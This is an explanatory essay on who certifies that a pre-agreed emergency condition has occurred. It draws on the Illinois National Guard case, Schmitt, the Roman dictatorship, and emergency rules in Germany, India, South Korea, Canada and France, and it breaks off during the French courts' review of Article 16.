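# Who certifies that an emergency condition agreed in advance has occurred

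## What it means to certify an emergency

Legislators, treaty negotiators and companies often specify in advance what someone may or must do if a certain condition occurs, such as an invasion, an epidemic, a run on a bank or a dangerous ability in an AI model. Certifying the emergency means stating, with official effect, that the condition has occurred. According to *State of Emergency*, an economic analysis of constitutional emergency provisions, about 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain such provisions, which usually cover who may declare an emergency, when, and with what powers.

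A recent American case concerned such a rule. A federal statute lets the president take a state's National Guard, a part-time force that normally answers to the governor, into federal service if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". On 4 October 2025 President Donald Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard to protect federal staff and property around Chicago, where an immigration crackdown had led to confrontations with residents, according to HSToday's *Supreme Court Blocks National Guard Deployment to Chicago*. Illinois sued. A federal judge blocked the deployment on 9 October, and the Supreme Court left that block in force on 23 December by six votes to three, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025). The justices accepted in the first line of *Trump v. Illinois* (2025)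 that federal officers had met significant resistance and some violence. The dispute was over whether this met the statute's condition, and whose judgment on that should count.

### The terms

The **trigger** is the condition, written down in advance, that brings special powers or duties into force when it occurs. In the Illinois case it was the president's inability to execute the laws with the regular forces. The **certifier** is the person or body whose statement makes the trigger count as met, and the **declaration** is the first official statement that it has been met. Some systems also require **confirmation** by a second body, often a legislature, without which the declaration never takes effect or soon lapses. **Review** is a later examination, usually by a court, of whether the declaration had good grounds.

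The **default** is what happens if the certifier says nothing. Depending on the rule, the powers may start, continue or lapse. Under the Guard statute, there is no call-up if the president says nothing. The default is important because in a crisis the people who are supposed to speak may be absent, divided or slow.

### Three questions that people merge

Certifying an emergency means determining whether the condition agreed in advance has occurred. Defining that condition and deciding what someone may do about it are separate questions, but in practice the three are not kept separate, and the Illinois litigation shows how.

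The Supreme Court's order rested mainly on how the majority defined the condition. It read "regular forces" as probably meaning the regular military. *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois*, by the law professor Jack Goldsmith (2025), explains that the president therefore had to show that he could not execute the laws even with the army. Proof that immigration officers could not cope would no longer be enough. Two lower courts had ruled more directly on whether the condition had occurred, and rejected the president's claim that the Chicago protests were a "rebellion or danger of rebellion" (GBH, 2025). Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch dissented. According to *Supreme Court Blocks A National Guard Deployment To Illinois* (2025), they would have given the president substantial deference (a court's practice of accepting the government's judgment unless it is plainly unreasonable)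 both in assessing the threat and in choosing the protective measures. A president may well know more than a judge about how to guard a building, but it doesn't follow that he should have the last word on whether the statute's condition exists.

When deciding whether an emergency exists is merged with deciding how to respond, views about the remedy influence the findings of fact. Someone who dislikes seeing soldiers in a city has a reason to deny that there is an emergency, and someone who wants them there has a reason to find one. Some of this influence is legitimate, since it seems sensible to want stronger proof before a drastic power than before a mild one. A vague trigger makes the problem worse because the certifier must interpret the words while deciding whether the facts fit them, and a trigger such as "danger of rebellion" also requires a forecast.

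A government that loses in court over one trigger can also look for another. According to Just Security, legal scholars thought Trump could still invoke the Insurrection Act, a separate statute on the domestic use of troops, or claim inherent constitutional authority to send active-duty forces. The Court's reasoning created new obstacles to both.

### Reporting a fact and creating a legal state

If a laboratory wrongly reports plague bacteria in a sample, the report is false and the sample is unchanged. A declaration of war, however, creates a state of war once the right person has said the right words. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle explains that a report has to fit the world, so a listener can call it true or false, whereas saying "I resign" or "you're fired" makes the world fit the words, provided that an institution exists and the speaker holds the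 right position in it.

Most emergency certificates do both jobs at once, and Searle had a category for this. An umpire who calls a runner out is claiming that a fielder tagged him off base, and that claim may be mistaken. But once the umpire has made the call and any appeal has upheld it, the runner is out for the purposes of baseball, whatever happened on the field. Searle explains that the argument has to end somewhere so that the next step can follow, such as the side retiring or the prisoner going to jail. He added that a judge or an umpire can lie when giving a ruling, but a person who declares war cannot, because the declaration doesn't report a prior fact.

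An emergency certifier's declaration, like an umpire's call, can be wrong or dishonest and still take effect, bringing the emergency powers into force. A **false alarm** is a declaration made when the condition has not occurred, and a **missed alarm** is a failure to declare the condition when it has. Neither term would make sense if the certificate itself created the emergency, the way saying "I resign" creates a resignation.

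Whoever drafts the rule decides how far a certificate can have legal effect when the facts don't support it. Britain's Parliament Act 1911, which lets the House of Commons pass certain bills without the consent of the House of Lords, is an extreme case. Under section 3, a certificate from the Speaker of the Commons is "conclusive for all purposes" and no court may question it, so even a mistaken certificate would settle a bill's legal status. The Guard statute has no such clause. It also requires that the president "is unable", not that he believes he is unable, which gave the judges a fact to check.

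### Schmitt: whoever decides is sovereign

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt made the best-known argument that no rule can settle in advance what counts as an emergency. His *Political Theology* (1922) begins, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He used "exception" to mean a danger so extreme that the state suspends its whole legal order. Schmitt later joined the Nazis and defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, and scholars still argue over whether his earlier theory leads to such views.

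Roughly, the argument is that a general rule cannot cover a total exception, because nobody can anticipate the details of an extreme emergency or list what may be needed to end it. So the rule cannot fully determine whether a real exception exists. The most a constitution can do is indicate who may act. If no checks bind that person, he is the sovereign, and he decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. The argument rests on a broader claim that legal rules presuppose a normal situation and cannot apply to chaos, so someone must first decide whether the situation is normal.

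One reply is that law contains rules about who decides as well as rules about what to decide. A legal system can name a body to interpret and apply each of its rules, including those on emergencies. Schmitt has a point in that people may then have to live with a final decision that is wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* denies that this makes the final decider a sovereign in the traditional sense. A baseball umpire's call is final, but the umpire is still bound by the rules. The entry also observes that in many Western democracies nobody seems able to suspend the law altogether, and it would be odd to conclude that those countries have no legal order.

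Schmitt's text is narrower than his slogan, because he wrote that not every emergency decree or police measure is an exception. On that definition, his argument doesn't cover a bank run, most epidemics, the deployment of 300 guardsmen, or most of the triggers that people actually write down. The step from "nobody can foresee the details" to "no rule can describe the condition" also looks too quick, since a drafter can write "invasion" without knowing who will invade.

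Schmitt did consider dividing the decision. Under Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution, the president declared the exception, and parliament could demand its end at any time. Schmitt thought such controls made the question of sovereignty less significant without eliminating it. That concession matters for anyone designing a certifier, because the main task is to make the final decider less significant.

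Another objection applies to both Schmitt and his liberal opponents. An essay on the legal blog Balkinization (2023) argued that emergencies seldom start suddenly or end neatly, and that governments in a crisis tend to produce large amounts of new law instead of suspending existing law. If that is right, a certifier often has to pick a point in a gradual change, and two honest people could pick points weeks apart.

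### Rome: separate the caller, the namer and the holder

Schmitt took from Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist, the idea that a ruler who had to consult a senate before setting the law aside would not be sovereign. Power would pass back and forth between the ruler and the senate, which Bodin considered absurd. The Roman Republic had a similar arrangement for three centuries.

A Roman dictator was a temporary official given command over a specific crisis, usually a military one. In *The Roman Dictatorship* (2022), the historian Bret Devereaux describes the customary procedure. The Senate advised the consuls, the two chief magistrates of the year, to appoint a dictator, but its advice did not bind them. One consul then named the dictator and could choose anyone except himself. In some cases an assembly may have voted to confer the power of command, though no record survives of a refusal.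 The dictator held office for a stated task and was to step down when he finished it or after six months, whichever came first.

The Romans had no written list of conditions that justified a dictator. They judged each threat as it came, and their safeguard was who took part in the decision. In a way this follows Schmitt's premise that the law can do little more than say who acts, but it avoids his conclusion by giving that role to several people.

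The arrangement could stall if the consuls refused to name a dictator. Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (translation of 1912) describes this happening in 431 BC, when reports reaching the city grew more alarming and the Senate wanted a dictator. The consuls, who quarrelled about everything else, both refused to name one. A senior senator appealed to the tribunes, officials who protected ordinary citizens, and they threatened the consuls with prison. The translator's note calls that step illegal, but the consuls gave in. They still could not agree on which of them should name the dictator, so they drew lots, and the winner chose his father-in-law. His choice followed the rule against naming himself but may not have served the rule's purpose.

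A certifier can also have a personal reason not to declare an emergency. After the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher bungled a command in 249 BC, the Senate told him to appoint a dictator. He was furious and named his own freedman, a former slave. Devereaux notes that the appointment was valid, although the man soon had to step down.

Devereaux thinks the arrangement worked, since none of the roughly 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC ended with the dictator seizing the state. Mark Wilson found one dictator in 66 cases who tried to stay on beyond his mandate, according to a 2022 review of his 2021 book, *Dictator*. It is hard to know how much the separation contributed to this record, because Devereaux also points to other restraints: the other magistrates stayed in office, the dictator could not make laws alone, the tribunes could obstruct him, and his soldiers were citizens serving a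 short campaign. The evidence is also limited. Ancient writers seldom recorded how much the Senate, the people or the consul influenced the choice, and Wilson doubts that a general six-month limit existed, since some dictators stayed longer.

In 82 BC, Sulla, a general who had just taken Rome by force, had the Senate pick an official whose only proper job was to hold elections, then made that official propose a law appointing Sulla dictator. Sulla's troops were killing his opponents by the thousand. Different people performed each step, but this made no difference because Sulla, who would receive the power, controlled them all.

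### The modern version, and judging one's own cause

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino gave the Roman idea its modern statement in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), which contrasts two models of emergency powers. In the constitutional model, the constitution itself provides for the powers, and in the Roman form of this model, one body declares the emergency and another exercises the powers. The holder has them for a limited time and uses them to restore the ordinary constitution. In the legislative model, parliament passes an ordinary statute that delegates special, temporary powers to the executive. Ferejohn and Pasquino observed that advanced democracies had largely stopped using the constitutional model and turned to statutes. Drafters therefore have to separate the two roles anew in each statute, and may not bother. The Guard statute lets the same president find the condition and command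 the troops. A constitution can also omit the separation. Under Article 16 of the French constitution, the president both decides that there is an emergency and acts on it.

The separation rests on an old legal maxim that no one should judge their own cause. People usually invoke it against a leader who gains power from declaring an emergency, but it applies equally to a party that would lose by the declaration. When a trigger imposes duties instead of granting powers, the likely failure is that a real emergency goes undeclared. The main concern is then **self-certification**, in which the party bound by the trigger also decides whether it has been met.

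### Points of comparison

Separation has drawbacks, as the Romans found in 431 BC. Five points show how mechanisms for certifying an emergency differ in balancing these drawbacks.

- **Who may start the process.** If only one person can, that person's reluctance is enough to produce a missed alarm. The Roman Senate could call for a dictator and could not make one.
- **Who holds the evidence.** A certifier that depends on the interested party for its facts is less independent than it looks on paper. In the Illinois case much of the account of obstruction and assault came from the federal government, which wanted the troops.
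- **How fast the body acts.** The measure is **delay**, the time between the condition occurring and its being certified. One consul could name a dictator overnight, while two consuls who disagreed needed a lottery.
- **What the default is.** A rule under which powers lapse unless someone renews them puts the work on those who want to keep them. A rule under which they continue puts it on everyone else.
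- **Who can overrule the certifier, and when.** In Illinois a judge stepped in five days after the call-up, and the Supreme Court's order came 75 days after that. Even then it was an interim order, with no full ruling on the merits.

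## How constitutions divide the power between governments and legislatures

A constitution can let the executive declare an emergency alone, require the legislature to confirm the executive's declaration, or leave the declaration to the legislature. Where the legislature has to confirm, it matters a great deal whether emergency powers start before or after the vote, and what happens if no vote takes place.

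### How common each arrangement is

The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt have done much of the quantitative work on constitutional emergency clauses. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), they turned the clauses into an index. A later book chapter of the same name extends many of the figures to 2017.

Most constitutions with emergency provisions give the head of state the power to declare an emergency. In 1950, 22 of 37 (59 percent) did so, and by 2017, 129 of 159 (81 percent) did, largely because most countries that became independent in the 1950s and 1960s wrote their constitutions that way. These figures somewhat overstate how often one person decides, since a ceremonial president often signs what the cabinet has decided. About another 10 percent give the power to the whole cabinet. Few constitutions explicitly give it to the legislature, though a separate dataset shows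 their share rising from 4.2 percent in 1979 to 10 percent in 2010.

Approval requirements have also become more common. In 1950, 44 percent of emergency constitutions required a body other than the declarer to approve the declaration, and by 2017, 56 percent did. The approving body is the first or only chamber of the legislature in 39 percent of cases, both chambers in 19 percent and the cabinet in 14 percent. These shares add up to more than 56 percent, so they presumably cover only the constitutions that require approval. If so, about a third of all emergency constitutions require legislative approval. Cabinet approval is a weak check when the president who declared the emergency also appointed the cabinet.

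That leaves 44 percent with no second approval. In some of these, the legislature itself may declare the emergency, so the share in which the executive acts alone is probably between a third and 44 percent. The range is rough because the figures come from different datasets and years.

The index has six parts. Three measure how hard it is to declare an emergency: who declares it, who approves it, and how broad the permitted grounds are. The others measure what the government gains, such as power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights or censor the press. The total runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no effective limits on the executive. Ghana's independence constitution of 1957 did not let the executive declare an emergency alone, and it scored 0.14. The 1969 constitution gave the head of government sole power to declare one and scored 0.51. Hungary's 2011 constitution scored 0.71.

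Democracies and autocracies have the same average score on the index, 0.31. The chapter gives several possible reasons, including that autocrats overstep the text and that countries have converged on standard wording. The wording of an emergency clause is a poor guide to what a government will do with it. The index also leaves out powers granted by ordinary statutes, which Canada and the United States use to handle most emergencies.

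There is some evidence that the rules still matter. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, studied what governments do after natural disasters and found that basic human rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare. They think the most plausible explanation for part of their results is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The finding is a correlation, and countries where emergencies are easier to declare may differ in other ways too.

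### Germany: a vote, a substitute and an automatic finding

West Germany added Article 115a to its constitution, the Basic Law, in 1968. It covers the "state of defence", in which armed force is attacking the federal territory or imminently threatens to. The English text on Legislationline, a database of legislation, sets out the normal procedure:

1. The federal government applies for a finding that the state of defence exists. Parliament cannot make the finding on its own initiative.
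2. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, votes. The finding needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and these must include a majority of all members.
3. The Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments sit, gives its consent.
4. The federal president publishes the finding in the official gazette, or by other means if time is short.

So the legislature makes the declaration, but only the executive can ask for it. Both have to agree that the condition exists before any powers start, which makes a false alarm unlikely but a missed one more likely. The Bundestag elected in 2025 has 630 members. If all of them vote, the government needs 420 votes, and the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens won 413 seats between them. A government backed by all three would still need votes from the Left or Alternative for Germany. Those parties might well provide them during an invasion, but would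 be less likely to if the threat were disputed.

If the situation demands immediate action and the Bundestag cannot convene in time or lacks a quorum, a Joint Committee makes the finding instead, again by two-thirds of the votes cast, which must include a majority of its members. Two-thirds of the committee's 48 members come from the Bundestag, in proportion to party strength, and the rest come from the Bundesrat. No federal minister may sit on it.

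Under Germany's Basic Law, the Joint Committee can take over the powers of both chambers of parliament during a state of defence if the committee itself certifies, by a two-thirds vote, that parliament is unable to meet. The committee might be tempted to stay in charge, but the Basic Law limits what it can do. The committee cannot amend or suspend the constitution, its laws expire no later than six months after the state of defence ends, and the two chambers can repeal them at any time.

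The last fallback needs no vote. A state of defence normally requires a finding by the competent federal authorities. If the country is under armed attack and they cannot make the finding at once, the law treats it as made and published at the moment the attack began. The president announces that time when circumstances permit.

The automatic finding covers only an actual attack. The drafters seem to have assumed that everyone would recognise an invasion, while a threat calls for judgment. As a result, if an attack is imminent and neither parliament nor the committee can act, there is no state of defence, however real the danger. Someone also has to determine whether the automatic finding has taken effect, but Article 115a names nobody to decide whether the authorities were unable to act. The answer would be clear after a strike on the capital, but if soldiers in unmarked uniforms crossed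 a border, officials might disagree about whether an armed attack had begun.

A finding that Germany is in a state of defence passes command of the armed forces to the chancellor and lets the federation legislate on matters that normally belong to the states. It can also extend the terms of the Bundestag members who vote on it, because a Bundestag whose term would expire during a state of defence sits until six months after the state of defence ends. The legislature therefore has an interest in the finding, though it is more independent than the chancellor here. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so nobody knows how well the design works.

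### India: repairing the rule after 1975

India's rule failed in practice, and Parliament then rewrote it. On the night of 25 June 1975 President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed proclaimed an emergency on the ground of "internal disturbance". He acted on the advice of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, whose election to Parliament a court had voided two weeks earlier. Ahmed signed before the cabinet had met. Police arrested opposition leaders overnight, and ministers heard about the proclamation the next morning. Both houses approved it that summer. The emergency was still formally in force when Gandhi lost an election in March 1977, and it ended within days. In 1978 the new Parliament amended Article 352 of the constitution. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Emergency Provisions* gives the article's current text.

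| | Before the 1978 amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic ground | "Internal disturbance" | "Armed rebellion" |
| Role of the cabinet | No written decision needed | Cabinet must send the president its decision in writing |
| Time for both houses to approve | Two months | One month |
| Majority in each house | Simple majority | Majority of all members, and two-thirds of those voting |
| Renewal | None needed once approved | Every six months, by the same majority |
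| Ending it early | No power for the lower house to force revocation | Lower house can force revocation by simple majority |

Most of these changes address what went wrong in 1975. Requiring a written cabinet decision stops a prime minister from going to the president without the cabinet. Because an emergency must now be renewed, one approval no longer lasts indefinitely. One-tenth of the lower house can also demand a special sitting on whether to end the emergency, and the house must then meet within 14 days. The two-thirds majority needed to continue an emergency is deliberately larger than the simple majority needed to end it.

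The two-thirds rule probably would not have stopped Gandhi, though it looks like the main reform. Her Congress party had won 352 of 518 lower-house seats in 1971, about 68 percent, and some of her opponents were in prison. The narrower trigger might have constrained her more, because the strikes and mass protests of 1975 would have been hard to call an armed rebellion. But the article still lets the certifier proclaim an emergency when the danger is only imminent.

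The same amendment introduced an outside certifier. Article 356 lets the central government take over a state whose own government has broken down. Since 1978, Parliament has been able to extend a takeover beyond one year only if a national emergency is in force in all or part of the state and the Election Commission certifies that elections there would be too difficult to hold. A body that knows about elections, rather than politicians, therefore decides that factual question.

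Its first serious test was in Punjab, which the central government took over in May 1987. Parliament amended the constitution in 1990 so that neither condition applied to that takeover, and further amendments in 1990 and 1991 raised the overall limit for Punjab from three years to five. An independent certifier gives limited protection if the legislature it restrains has enough votes to remove it.

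### Ackerman's rising supermajorities

India and Germany each set a required majority that stays the same. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, argued that the majority should rise each time the government asks for more time. Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he expected more terrorist attacks and feared that politicians would use the panic after each one to pass restrictions that would never be lifted. Under his proposal, an emergency would expire at the end of each period below unless the legislature voted to continue it.

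| Period | Support needed in the legislature |
|---|---|
| First week, or up to two if the legislature is not in session | None; the executive acts alone |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority |
| Next two months | 60 percent |
| Next two months | 70 percent |
| Each further two months | 80 percent |

After six or seven months, then, just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency. Ackerman thought few modern societies could sustain 80 percent support for long unless terrorists kept striking. He also expected the rule to affect behaviour from the start. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers with restraint, and a governing party can't easily campaign as the nation's saviour when the emergency depends on its rivals' votes. Legislators with doubts could vote yes in the first weeks, when people are frightened and those votes would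 make little difference, and later vote no without looking weak.

Ackerman saw that rising vote thresholds give the government a stronger motive to hide embarrassing facts, so he wanted opposition members to hold the majority on the committees overseeing the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates for each chair, and the governing party would pick the one it disliked least. The executive would have to give these committees immediate access to all documents, and the committees would report to the legislature before each renewal vote. This part of the plan has received less attention than the rising thresholds, but it may matter as much, because a legislature can hardly check the government's claims if it depends on the government for the facts.

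Ackerman compared his scheme with existing constitutions. He worried that Germany's state of defence continues until both chambers vote to end it. Poland's president could declare an emergency for 90 days and extend it once, for 60 days, with the consent of the lower house. Ackerman objected that the emergency then had to end even if the danger continued, which encouraged officials to break the law. South Africa's constitution came closest to his scheme. Its parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it for up to three months by simple majority, and every later extension needs 60 percent. But a supermajority restrains a government only if it is larger than the government's own share of the seats, and the African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, enough to meet the 60 percent threshold alone.

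The main reply came from Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, also American law professors, in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004). They doubted that repeated votes would make legislators more careful, citing research on group decisions in which people hide their doubts to protect their reputations and like-minded groups move toward extremes. Each new vote could then entrench the two sides or draw undecided legislators to the majority, though they conceded that nobody could know this in advance. By their account, Ackerman argued in *This Is Not a War* (2004) that such research applies better to juries than to legislatures. Neither side had evidence from a working escalator, so the point remains speculative.

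Tribe and Gudridge argued that having an official emergency label creates pressure to use it, which can lead to false alarms. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that this was not an emergency. After several declarations that look unnecessary in hindsight, the public may stop believing them. Ackerman relied on a simple majority for the first vote, so the escalator would shorten this kind of false alarm but not prevent it. Tribe and Gudridge also thought that six months was a long time. If attacks came every five years, as they imagined, the country would spend about a tenth of its time under emergency rule.

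Ackerman's critics also objected to his trigger. He would allow a declaration of emergency only after an actual attack, because he thought "clear and present danger" was too easy to manipulate. But a government that can prevent an attack by detaining or watching suspects needs those powers beforehand. Tribe and Gudridge wrote that the country would want them on 10 September even more than on 12 September. This seems the harder objection to answer. Ackerman also defended the rule on the grounds that a state of emergency exists to reassure a shaken public, and his critics replied that a government's first job is to stop the attack. Germany accepts a threatened attack as a trigger but requires a two-thirds vote, which is another way to limit the risk of manipulation.

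Another difficulty with using the escalator to certify an emergency is that the required vote rises even if the danger is just as great after four months. The rising threshold reflects a judgment that long emergencies do more harm, which concerns the remedy rather than the danger. That may be a good reason to make renewal harder, but an 80 percent rule can also end emergency powers while the danger continues, because 21 percent of legislators want a concession on something else.

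### South Korea: six hours in December 2024

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law alone. Under Article 77, he must notify the National Assembly without delay. He must lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members ask him to, but it continues if the Assembly does nothing. The Assembly had 300 members in 2024, so a request needed 151 votes.

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:27 pm on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and sympathising with North Korea. A military decree that took effect at 11 pm banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police blocked the gates of the parliamentary compound, and some members, including the Speaker, climbed over the fence. Special forces landed by helicopter shortly before midnight and later broke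 windows to get into the main building. Staff inside held them back with furniture and fire extinguishers.

At about 1 am on 4 December, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. The vote came a little over two and a half hours after the declaration. At about 4:27 am, Yoon announced that he would lift martial law, and his cabinet approved the decision minutes later. The whole episode lasted about six hours. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office.

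The Assembly came closer to failing than the vote suggests. The emergency would continue unless legislators voted to end it, so Yoon only had to keep attendance below 151, and 40 more absences would have been enough. Under a rule like India's, where a proclamation lapses unless the legislature approves it, a government that locks out the legislature shortens its own emergency. But that rule would still have left Yoon a month to use the powers, so it would need a very short deadline to help in a case like this.

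If emergency powers end by default when the legislature cannot meet, an invader could deprive the defenders of those powers by scattering parliament. Germany's Joint Committee exists to cover this case. Drafters choosing a default therefore have to guess whether the government or an enemy is more likely to prevent the legislature from meeting.

### Canada: nine days in February 2022

In early 2022, truck drivers and others protesting COVID-19 rules occupied the centre of Ottawa and blocked several border crossings. On 14 February, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act of 1988. The powers took effect immediately. The Act gave the government seven sitting days to put a motion to confirm the declaration before each house of Parliament, and a vote against the motion in either house would have revoked the declaration.

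The government met the deadline easily, and the House of Commons confirmed the declaration on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. By then police had cleared the streets of Ottawa and banks had frozen protesters' accounts. Trudeau argued that the emergency was not over because the blockades could return. He revoked the declaration on 23 February while the Senate was still debating the motion, and it never voted.

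Canada's House of Commons confirmed the emergency after most of the work was done, and the government revoked the declaration before the Senate voted. The government may have wanted to avoid a defeat there, or it may have concluded that the danger had passed. Either way, the Senate never recorded a view on whether the emergency condition had existed. A court later considered that question and ruled against the government.

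The Commons vote was also about more than whether there was an emergency. Trudeau's Liberals had no majority and relied on the New Democrats, who supported the motion. Trudeau indicated that he regarded the vote as a test of confidence in his government. Two Liberal members with doubts about the emergency, Joël Lightbound and Nathaniel Erskine-Smith, said this affected their decision, and both voted yes. A member who thought the statutory condition had not been met could vote no only by risking an election.

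### How often legislatures refuse

Refusals are hard to count because the comparative index records what constitutions require, not how legislators voted. Even a complete list of votes would be misleading, since governments choose what to submit. A government that expects to lose may not declare an emergency at all, so there would be no vote to count. Others may revoke a declaration early or try to prevent the vote, as Yoon did.

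The closest broad evidence comes from *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022), which examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate the constitution. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. The extra requirement might provoke governments into evading it, or violations may be more common simply because a longer procedure has more steps to break. The finding is a reason not to judge a confirmation rule by its text, but it is a weak argument for dropping the rule.

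Party control of the legislature fits the decisions in the famous cases fairly well. Gandhi had the votes in 1975 and Trudeau had an ally, and both won approval. Israel's parliament may extend an emergency by simple majority for up to a year at a time, and Ackerman noted in 2004 that the country had been under a state of emergency since its creation. In South Korea, where the legislature refused, opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats. Their members cast 172 of the 190 votes against the emergency, so they would have reached the required 151 without Yoon's party.

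Still, 18 members of Yoon's own party joined them, and the party's leader had publicly opposed martial law within the hour. Some of the party's other 90 members could not get in and some had gathered at party headquarters, so their absence doesn't necessarily mean they supported Yoon. An extreme enough declaration can evidently split a governing party. These few cases also became well known because something dramatic happened, so they cannot show how much of the variation party control explains.

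The form of government probably matters too. A South Korean legislator could reject the president's declaration of emergency without bringing down the government, because the president does not depend on the Assembly's support to stay in office. In a parliamentary system like Canada's, the cabinet survives only while the lower house supports it, so it can turn a vote on whether an emergency exists into a vote on whether it should stay in office. Requiring a supermajority larger than the government's share of seats weakens this pressure, because the government then needs votes from legislators whose careers do not depend on its survival, but it also allows those legislators to cause a missed alarm.

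## France's Article 16: the president decides and a council gives its opinion

In France, the president alone decides whether an emergency exists under Article 16 of the constitution, and parliament has no vote. The president must first consult several officials and the Constitutional Council, which must publish its opinion with reasons. This puts the decision under some scrutiny, but it is a weaker check than requiring a second body to confirm the emergency.

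### Two conditions, four consultations

Article 16, as printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Constitution*, sets two conditions joined by "and". There must be a serious and immediate threat to the institutions of the Republic, the independence of the nation, the integrity of its territory or the fulfilment of its international commitments, and the regular functioning of the constitutional public authorities must be interrupted. Even an invasion would therefore not be enough if the government and parliament could still do their work.

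The procedure runs as follows:

1. The president officially consults the prime minister, the presidents of the National Assembly and the Senate, and the Constitutional Council, whose main job is to check whether laws are constitutional. None of their views binds him.
2. The Council meets at once and gives an opinion on whether both conditions hold. A 1958 ordinance requires it to give reasons and publish them.
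3. The president invokes the article, without needing the prime minister's signature, and informs the nation in a message.
4. Parliament meets as of right, meaning that nobody has to summon it. The president cannot dissolve the National Assembly while he holds the powers.
5. The president takes the measures that the circumstances require, with the aim of getting the public authorities working again as soon as possible. He consults the Council on these measures too, but it doesn't have to publish those opinions.

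The powers have no expiry date, so by default they continue until the president gives them up. Chevallier (1962), in *L'article 16 de la Constitution Française*, defended this design by arguing that Article 5 makes the president the guardian of the constitution. He accepted that it makes the president a judge in his own case, and that the whole arrangement depends on one person's integrity.

### April to September 1961

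Charles de Gaulle, the first president under this constitution, is the only one to have used Article 16. On the night of 21 April 1961, four retired generals and troops loyal to them seized power in Algiers to stop him from granting Algeria independence. The next day the government declared a state of emergency under an ordinary statute, and de Gaulle wrote to the Council about possibly applying Article 16.

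The Council replied on 23 April. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Avis du 23 avril 1961* (1961) found that the generals were in open rebellion, were issuing measures reserved for parliament or the government, had detained a government minister and the highest civil and military authorities in Algeria, and openly meant to take power in the whole country. The Council concluded that these acts seriously and immediately threatened the institutions, that the public authorities could not function "in a regular manner", and that both conditions were therefore met.

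The constitution's wording is stricter, requiring that the authorities' regular functioning be interrupted. In Paris the government was at work, the Council had answered within a day, and parliament was about to open its spring session. Chevallier pointed out that the Council could have approved the president's plan without loosening the test, by finding that the authorities' functioning was interrupted in Algeria. He thought the Council had very probably chosen the broader wording on purpose.

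De Gaulle invoked the article that evening, less than two days after the rising began. The putsch collapsed on the night of 25 April, when it became clear that most of the army would not follow the generals. Parliament had met that day. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1961) records that it heard a message from the president and a statement by the prime minister, without debate.

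De Gaulle nevertheless kept the powers until 29 September, 159 days after he took them. Besides the decisions that opened and closed the period, he issued 16 general decisions, ten of them by 4 May. Those ten raised the limit on police custody from five days to fifteen, allowed the authorities to ban publications that supported subversion, and created two special military courts. Most of the later ones dealt with retiring or promoting officers, removing police officials and reassigning judges in Algeria. Chevallier read them all and found that they all concerned the consequences of the putsch. He praised de Gaulle for not using the powers to legislate on other subjects.

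There is little evidence that the second condition was met in those months. On 18 July the National Assembly passed a bill to change the dates of its own sessions, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi constitutionnelle* (1961). The bill needed a third reading because the Senate had rejected it, so both chambers were evidently still working. As soon as the episode was over, Senator Pierre Marcilhacy proposed repealing Article 16. In *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle tendant à abroger l'article 16*, Marcilhacy (1961) granted that one could call de Gaulle's use of the powers moderate, but argued that the public authorities had had the means to do their work.

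Parliament was supposed to watch the president during this time, but in late summer they disagreed over what it could do. Members wanted to meet in September, outside the normal session, to deal with farming. De Gaulle wrote on 31 August that they could meet and talk, but that he would regard any legislation as contrary to the constitution. On 12 September, 72 deputies moved to censure the government. The Assembly's president asked the Council whether the motion was in order, and the Council replied that the constitution did not give it the power to answer that question. The Assembly's president then ruled the motion out of order, relying largely on de Gaulle's letter and an earlier presidential message, so de Gaulle had in effect set the limits on parliament's oversight of him.

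De Gaulle never explained clearly why he stopped using Article 16 at the end of September, and he kept several of the measures in force until July 1962. Chevallier thought that the period had been abnormally long and that nothing had prevented normal government once the rebels surrendered. He suggested that the delay was due to terrorism, which had nearly killed de Gaulle, and to the Council's opinion of 23 April, written during the putsch. A government under constant threat of attack can plausibly be said not to function "in a regular manner", even if nobody has interrupted it, so that loose phrase in the opinion may have helped to justify keeping the powers for months after the putsch.

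### What the courts refused to examine

Rubin de Servens and several others challenged the decision of 3 May 1961 that set up one of the military courts. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected their case on 2 March 1962. Guillaumin's *La justiciabilité des actes de l'administration* reprints the two-paragraph ruling.

The judges first classed the decision to invoke Article 16 as an *acte de gouvernement*, a political act that French courts decline to examine. They held that they could not assess its legality or control how long it applied, so no litigant could ask them to rule on whether the conditions had existed in April or had ended by May.

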